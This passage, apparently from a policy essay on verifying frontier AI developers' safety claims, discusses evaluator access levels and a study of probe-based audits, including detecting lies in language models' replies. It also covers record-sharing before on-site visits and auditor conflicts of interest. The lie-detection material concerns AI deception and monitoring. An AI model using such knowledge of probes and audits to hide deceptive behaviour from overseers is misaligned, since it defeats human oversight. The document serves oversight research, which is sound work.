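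- **AL2**: they also get limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, and substantial information about it. This might suit a large jump in capability.
- **AL3**: they have full access to the internals, can train the model further and receive comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access because an evaluator with AL3 access for three days may reach weaker conclusions than one with AL1 access for two months.

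### How much access does an audit need?

Goyal and colleagues measured how far one resource can replace another in an audit. They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out an audit task from whatever the auditor can see. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They first gave the probe only the model's final output, then added the model's raw scores or word probabilities, and then its internal layers one at a time, from the output back towards the input.

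| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access to internal layers, especially those near the input |
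| Detect lies in a model's replies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

For the fairness task, a developer could make up for withholding its model's internals by allowing more queries. For lie detection, access to one internal layer was crucial, but access to further layers added little. On kinds of lies missing from the probe's training data, more access sometimes didn't help at all, but using a larger probe still did.

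The second task most resembles checking an evaluation record. The simulated developer answers the auditor's question with the model's genuine response to a different question, much as a dishonest developer might pair a dangerous prompt with a harmless answer. Access to the model's internals was decisive in this task, so a verifier who suspects false records should ask for that access before asking for more transcripts.

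These results aren't enough to decide what a frontier audit should require. The first two tasks used small classifiers, and a different probe might do better with the same resources. The researchers also knew the right answers, which a real auditor doesn't. They didn't include documentation or logs among the three resources they tested, although they say the same method could include them. An experiment that varied the number of committed batches or training transcripts would help auditors decide how much to request before a visit.

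### Should records come before the visit?

The best argument for starting with records is that few people can do this work. Apollo's team of six will spend four months on four claims about one developer, which is about 500 working days if all of them work full-time. The Hugging Face investigators had 18 working days between them. At Apollo's rate, assessing ten developers once a year would take 20 specialists working full-time. If records can show which claims look doubtful, those specialists can spend more of their time on those claims.

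Shared records can also give outside evaluators more time to prepare before a release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. If a developer shared records during training, they could prepare their questions weeks earlier.

Reading records also takes work, as the Hugging Face investigators found. Developers need staff to select files, remove secrets and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this. Arithmetic checks on a training log take so little labour that auditors should do them before any visit. Reading a million transcripts beforehand is harder to justify, because an hour with the engineer who ran the test may be as useful as a week of reading.

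An on-site visit may leak less information than sharing records beforehand, unless the verifier sees only small samples of those records. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries use on site, including document rooms, escorts, temporary accounts and access limited to what each person's role requires. A developer that would never send its training code to an auditor might let her read it in its own offices. She could still remember what she read and carry ideas to the next developer she audits, which hashes and locked rooms can't prevent.

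Critics can object that sharing records before an audit gives the developer time to prepare a favourable account. Commitments stop the developer from rewriting a record, but not from choosing how to explain it or coaching the staff who will answer questions about it. The developer can also influence the audit's scope and report. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face investigators worked on seven questions agreed in advance and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

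Some of this is reasonable, because publishing an unfixed security flaw would help attackers. Company review also doesn't necessarily soften a report. METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's methods for testing an open-weight model, and OpenAI's review led to one material edit, the removal of a reference to a confidential draft. METR kept its conclusions. Coaching is a more serious risk. To reduce it, the verifier could withhold its questions until it arrives, visit within days of the last opening, and interview people it has chosen from the records.

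A records review can also give false reassurance, because a minister or customer who sees the word "verified" may not ask how many breaches the review would have missed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 developers are in breach of a rule, and a review catches half of them without accusing anyone wrongly. Of the 975 that pass, 25 are still in breach, so a pass lowers the chance of a breach from 5% to 2.6%. That helps an inspector decide where to go next, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that a model is safe.

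Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state its scope, its assurance level and the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings expire when those conditions change. These details would help expert readers, but a developer's press release will probably omit most of them. It is safer for the verifier to withhold any overall verdict after the records stage and publish only which claims it has checked and whether it plans an on-site audit.

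The last objection concerns the evaluator's financial ties to the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but says the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. NPR notes that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers.

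*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this kind of arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. The paper proposes that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to rotate after a set period. At 2025 levels of spending, each large company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, so the proposed contributions look affordable.

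Auditors that refuse developers' money can still have other ties to them. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, point to its links with Anthropic's investors and staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, work on standard terms and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include conflict disclosures and waiting periods.

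The objection applies at least as strongly to on-site audits, because evaluators who spend months inside a company have more opportunity to become dependent on it than those who review its files from outside. Committed records also offer a partial remedy, since a second auditor, paid by somebody else, could open the same batches and transcripts a year later and check whether the first auditor's conclusions hold.
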